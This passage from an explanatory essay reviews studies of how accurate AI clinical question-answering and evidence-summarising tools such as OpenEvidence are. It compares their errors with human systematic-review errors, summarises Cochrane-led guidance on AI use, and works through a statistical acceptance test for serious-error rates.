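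*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic material, 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. In a blinded comparison, 149 doctors judged pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7 points, Claude -1.5, Gemini -2.1 and GPT-5.5 -21.1.

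This is good evidence that doctors prefer OpenEvidence's answers. Doctors without an account also preferred them, though by a smaller margin. But these preferences don't give an error rate, because the better of two answers can still be wrong. Doctors took a median of about two minutes per rating, which is too short to check an answer against the trials. In the main analysis they did not see the citations, yet OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources, so some of the ratings probably reflect a general impression. OpenEvidence also sent out the surveys, under a plan agreed with the researchers.

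In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries tried OpenEvidence on ten common conditions and rated about 88 per cent of the searches as completely or almost entirely accurate. These clinicians also wrote the study, and they gave only 80 ratings.

Other tests found mistakes. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study in which OpenEvidence recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart drug and answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply. These examples do not show how often OpenEvidence makes mistakes, but Jung and colleagues found that about half of its conclusions contained at least one fact that the Cochrane review contradicted.

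The favourable and unfavourable results may both be right, because the questions differ. Clinical guidelines answer many everyday questions, while Jung and colleagues asked questions that need a systematic review. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* found the same difference with general-purpose models, which correctly answered about 90 per cent of questions from guidelines and 50 to 60 per cent of questions from reviews.

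These studies graded answers or counted queries but did not follow patients, so they do not show whether patients were harmed. Anupam Jena, corresponding author of the *JAMA* study, said there was still little information on how AI use affects patients.

### Why fluent text worried review experts

For *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of Large Language Models*, Yun, Trikalinos and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 experts on systematic reviews from five countries, including methodologists, journal editors and a guideline developer. Each expert read up to three texts that ChatGPT or one of two scientific models had written from the title of a review, without any studies. One text was on the subject of a review the expert had worked on.

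All 16 found at least some of the texts almost indistinguishable from real reviews at first glance. This worried them mainly because readers tend to take a formal scientific style as a sign that someone has done the work, and these models could produce the style without doing the work. One professor, reading about a topic they had reviewed, found that the model "made jumps to conclusions" for which the review team had found no evidence. A clinical researcher thought that "even an expert can be fooled by this".

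Ten of the experts feared misleading conclusions, and 11 worried about members of the public using the models directly. A journal editor asked who would correct the record after an error, since a journal can go back to an author but not to a program. Four thought the models would copy the mediocre methods of the average published review and so add to the number of bad reviews.

They also saw uses for automated summaries. About half would have liked a first draft to build on, and nine would have liked a template of headings. Others suggested plain-language summaries, short digests of single studies, and checking a human draft against an automated summary, which might reveal a bias or a missing study. In all of these uses, someone who knows the evidence reads the text before anyone acts on it.

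One of the main complaints in the interviews, which took place in the spring of 2023, was that nobody could tell where a statement came from. That complaint applies less to a tool that links its answers to papers. But links do not remove the problem, because research can exist and still not fit the question, as in the miscarriage example.

### How often human reviewers get it wrong

The case for automation is that reviews are slow to produce and go out of date, so a doctor who refuses an imperfect automated summary may be left with an old review or none. But in FHI 360's *Why we need to explore the use of AI in evidence synthesis*, James Thomas, a senior editor of Cochrane's handbook, warns that decision-makers may come to rely on less accurate automated syntheses because they are available in time.

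Human reviewers also make mistakes at every stage. One person screening abstracts alone has about a 13 per cent risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, according to Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found error rates of up to 50 per cent in the studies they reviewed. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* cites an earlier check that found errors in 20 of 34 Cochrane reviews. It also reports that the errors made no statistically significant difference to the key outcomes wherever researchers had checked for one.

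The most important test of a written conclusion is whether a second team would get the same result. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) had two experienced reviewers redo one meta-analysis from each of ten reviews without knowing the original results. The reviewers selected the eligible studies from those the original team had considered, extracted the data and did the calculations.

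| | First attempt | After investigating the differences |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate or width of interval differed by more than 10% | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Direction or significance changed | 1 of 10 (interval 1 to 40%) | 0 of 10 (interval 0 to 28%) |

The numbers often changed, but the finding usually stayed the same. The one change in significance arose because the study's coordinator had not passed on a criterion for including or excluding trials by length of follow-up, so the new team left out a trial that the original team had used. Only ten of the 300 reviews in the original sample met the entry criteria, so the study was very small and its reviews were unusually well reported. Hamilton and colleagues also cite a less reassuring study of treatments for irritable bowel syndrome, in which correcting the reviewers' errors reversed the significance of four of 16 meta-analyses.

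A summariser that disagrees with a review is therefore not always wrong, and a target of 100 per cent agreement would be unfair. But these figures do not mean that language models are as reliable as people. The human teams could publish their data and methods for others to check, and repeating a review usually changed the numbers slightly without changing the conclusion about whether the treatment worked.

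*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods of data extraction side by side in six reviews that were then in progress. In one, a Claude model extracted the data and a person checked it, while in the other, people did everything.

| | Claude, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing data | 9.0% | 11.0% |
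| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The models, from Claude 2.1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so a current one might do better. The result supports using a model for extraction when a person checks its work. It does not show that the output was safe before the check, and it does not cover the writing of conclusions.

### What the professional bodies ask for

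The position statement that gives the figure for screening is the joint policy of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish systematic reviews. Under the policy, authors may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity. A person must oversee its use, and the authors remain responsible for everything in the review, including the decision to use AI.

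Authors must declare any use of AI to make or suggest a judgement. This includes combining data from two or more studies, grading certainty, and drafting text on the overall strength of the evidence. They should name the tool, its version and the date, explain why they used it, cite evidence that it works for this purpose, and disclose any financial interest in it. They generally don't need to declare using AI to correct spelling or grammar.

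Flemyng and colleagues ask developers to publish three things: how the tool works and its terms of use, full reports of how they trained and tested it, and its strengths, limitations and possible biases. The four organisations cannot force a company to publish any of this. They can only make it hard for their authors to justify using a tool if its developer hasn't published this information.

The policy rests on RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), a set of three guidance papers by more than 30 authors. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, present its checklist for choosing a tool, which covers the tool's purpose, the data behind it, its validation, whether the team can use it properly, and its legal terms. A team should consider not using a tool if:

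- nobody has published a validation in a relevant setting;
- the claims rest only on the developer's own tests;
- there is no way to audit the output;
- the developer does not answer questions.

A medical student who scored 95 per cent after seeing a leaked exam paper may know less medicine than one who scored 68 per cent without seeing it. Similarly, any model tested on reviews that were in its training data may score well without being able to summarise new evidence as accurately.

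Thomas and Hair's slides, *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, state that "Summarisation is not synthesis". They say that tools for screening and data extraction need validation within the review, so that the review team knows how well they perform on its material, while text drafted by a model needs a person to verify it.

None of this guidance gives an acceptable error rate for a written conclusion. In *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner acknowledges that the field has not agreed on what counts as good enough, and that nobody has yet measured how AI errors affect the conclusions of reviews. Cochrane's own trial, described in *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026), should help. The plan is to compare AI tools with people during real updates of Cochrane reviews, dropping weak tools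 and adding new ones along the way.

The trial's designers chose thresholds under which a tool fails if more than 3 per cent of its extracted data contain a major error, meaning one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrected it. That limit is close to the 2.7 per cent for people in the earlier comparison. The trial tests only screening and extraction, so a product that writes conclusions needs a separate test.

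### A worked acceptance test

Such a test starts from the same questions as any medical study. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists them as the research question, the reference standard and the size of the sample. For a summariser, the question could be how often it makes a serious error about the main finding of a review. The test could run like this:

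1. Fix the model version, the prompt and the sources it may search.
2. Draw 300 reviews at random from those published after the model's training ended. If the system can search the web, block the reviews themselves.
3. Choose one outcome from each review before generating anything, and take its pooled estimate and grade of certainty from the review's tables.
4. Have two raters label the direction, significance and certainty in each generated summary, without seeing the review. Mix in some human-written conclusions, so that the raters don't know which texts came from the model. A third person settles disagreements.
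5. Compare the labels with the review, and count serious errors separately from lesser ones.

The definition of a serious error has to be in writing before the test begins. Here it is applied to the heart failure tablet, which probably reduces hospital admissions and has an unclear effect on deaths:

| Generated sentence | Direction | Significance | Certainty | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The tablet probably raises hospital admissions." | Wrong | Right | Right | Serious |
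| "The tablet reduces deaths." | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Serious |
| "The tablet has no effect on deaths." | Right | Right | Wrong | Serious |
| "The tablet reduces hospital admissions." | Right | Right | "Probably" missing | Moderate |

The third sentence reports a lack of evidence for an effect as evidence that there is no effect. It passes the checks for direction and significance, so the error shows up only in the separate label for certainty. Removing all doubt from a very low-certainty finding should count as a serious error, because it could lead a doctor to prescribe a useless drug. Dropping "probably" from a moderate-certainty finding is less dangerous.

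Because review authors can be wrong too, an independent expert should decide whether the summary or the review is at fault in each apparent serious error. The expert should not know which text is the system's, and should also examine some of the pairs that agree. Otherwise the check favours the system over the reviewers whenever the two disagree.

Suppose the system makes no serious errors in 300 summaries. If its true error rate is p and the summaries are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce a clean run 5 per cent of the time:

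(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

So the true rate could still be about 1 per cent. For large samples, dividing three by the number of summaries gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

| Summaries | Serious errors found | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
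| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The upper limit on the error rate applies to the whole sample, and the limit for any part of it is higher. If 60 of the 300 reviews found the evidence very uncertain, finding no serious errors in those 60 would still allow an error rate of up to 4.9 per cent, and models handle this kind of evidence worst. The limit also depends on how many serious errors the raters notice. If they notice only 80 per cent, the limit for the full sample rises from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent.

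It takes far fewer summaries to reject a poor system than to approve a good one. A system that makes a serious error in a tenth of its summaries has only a 4 per cent chance of making none in the first 30. Judging by the published results, many systems would probably fail at about that point, so it makes sense to rate a small batch first and continue only if it contains no serious errors.

### A first draft and a bedside answer

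The test above is stricter than necessary for a review team that wants a first draft. The team has read the trials and will rewrite the text, so the conclusion should be tested after they have checked it. A study modelled on Gartlehner and colleagues' comparison of extraction methods could give some teams a draft, have others write from scratch, and count the serious errors in the finished conclusions. A tool is worth having if teams that use it work faster and make serious errors no more often. One of the experts in the 2023 interviews pointed out that the time saved has to exceed the time spent verifying every number. There is also a risk that reviewers who start from a fluent draft will keep its conclusion, and only a comparison of finished texts would reveal that.

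A bedside answer usually gets no such check. The reader may have only a few minutes and is often working outside their own specialty, so the test has to cover the unedited answer, including the search that produced it. The sample should also include questions that clinicians ask, in their own words, since the wording can change the answer.

Even a serious error rate of 1 per cent may be too high. In a press release about its funding, OpenEvidence reported about 18 million clinical consultations in December 2025. If a third of them concerned treatment, as in the *JAMA* study, a 1 per cent rate would mean about 60,000 seriously wrong answers that month. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured OpenEvidence's rate in this way. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 summaries without a serious error, and the result holds only for the version tested. A company that updates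 its model every few weeks could not repeat the test for each version, but it could have independent raters check a random sample of live answers every month and publish the number of serious errors.

Some errors matter less if the summary shows the evidence behind it. A bedside tool should give the pooled estimate, its confidence interval and the reviewers' grade of certainty, with a link to the review. The tool should also make clear when it has found no review. Until a tool has passed a test of these requirements, a clinician can use it to find the relevant review or guideline and take the finding from there.
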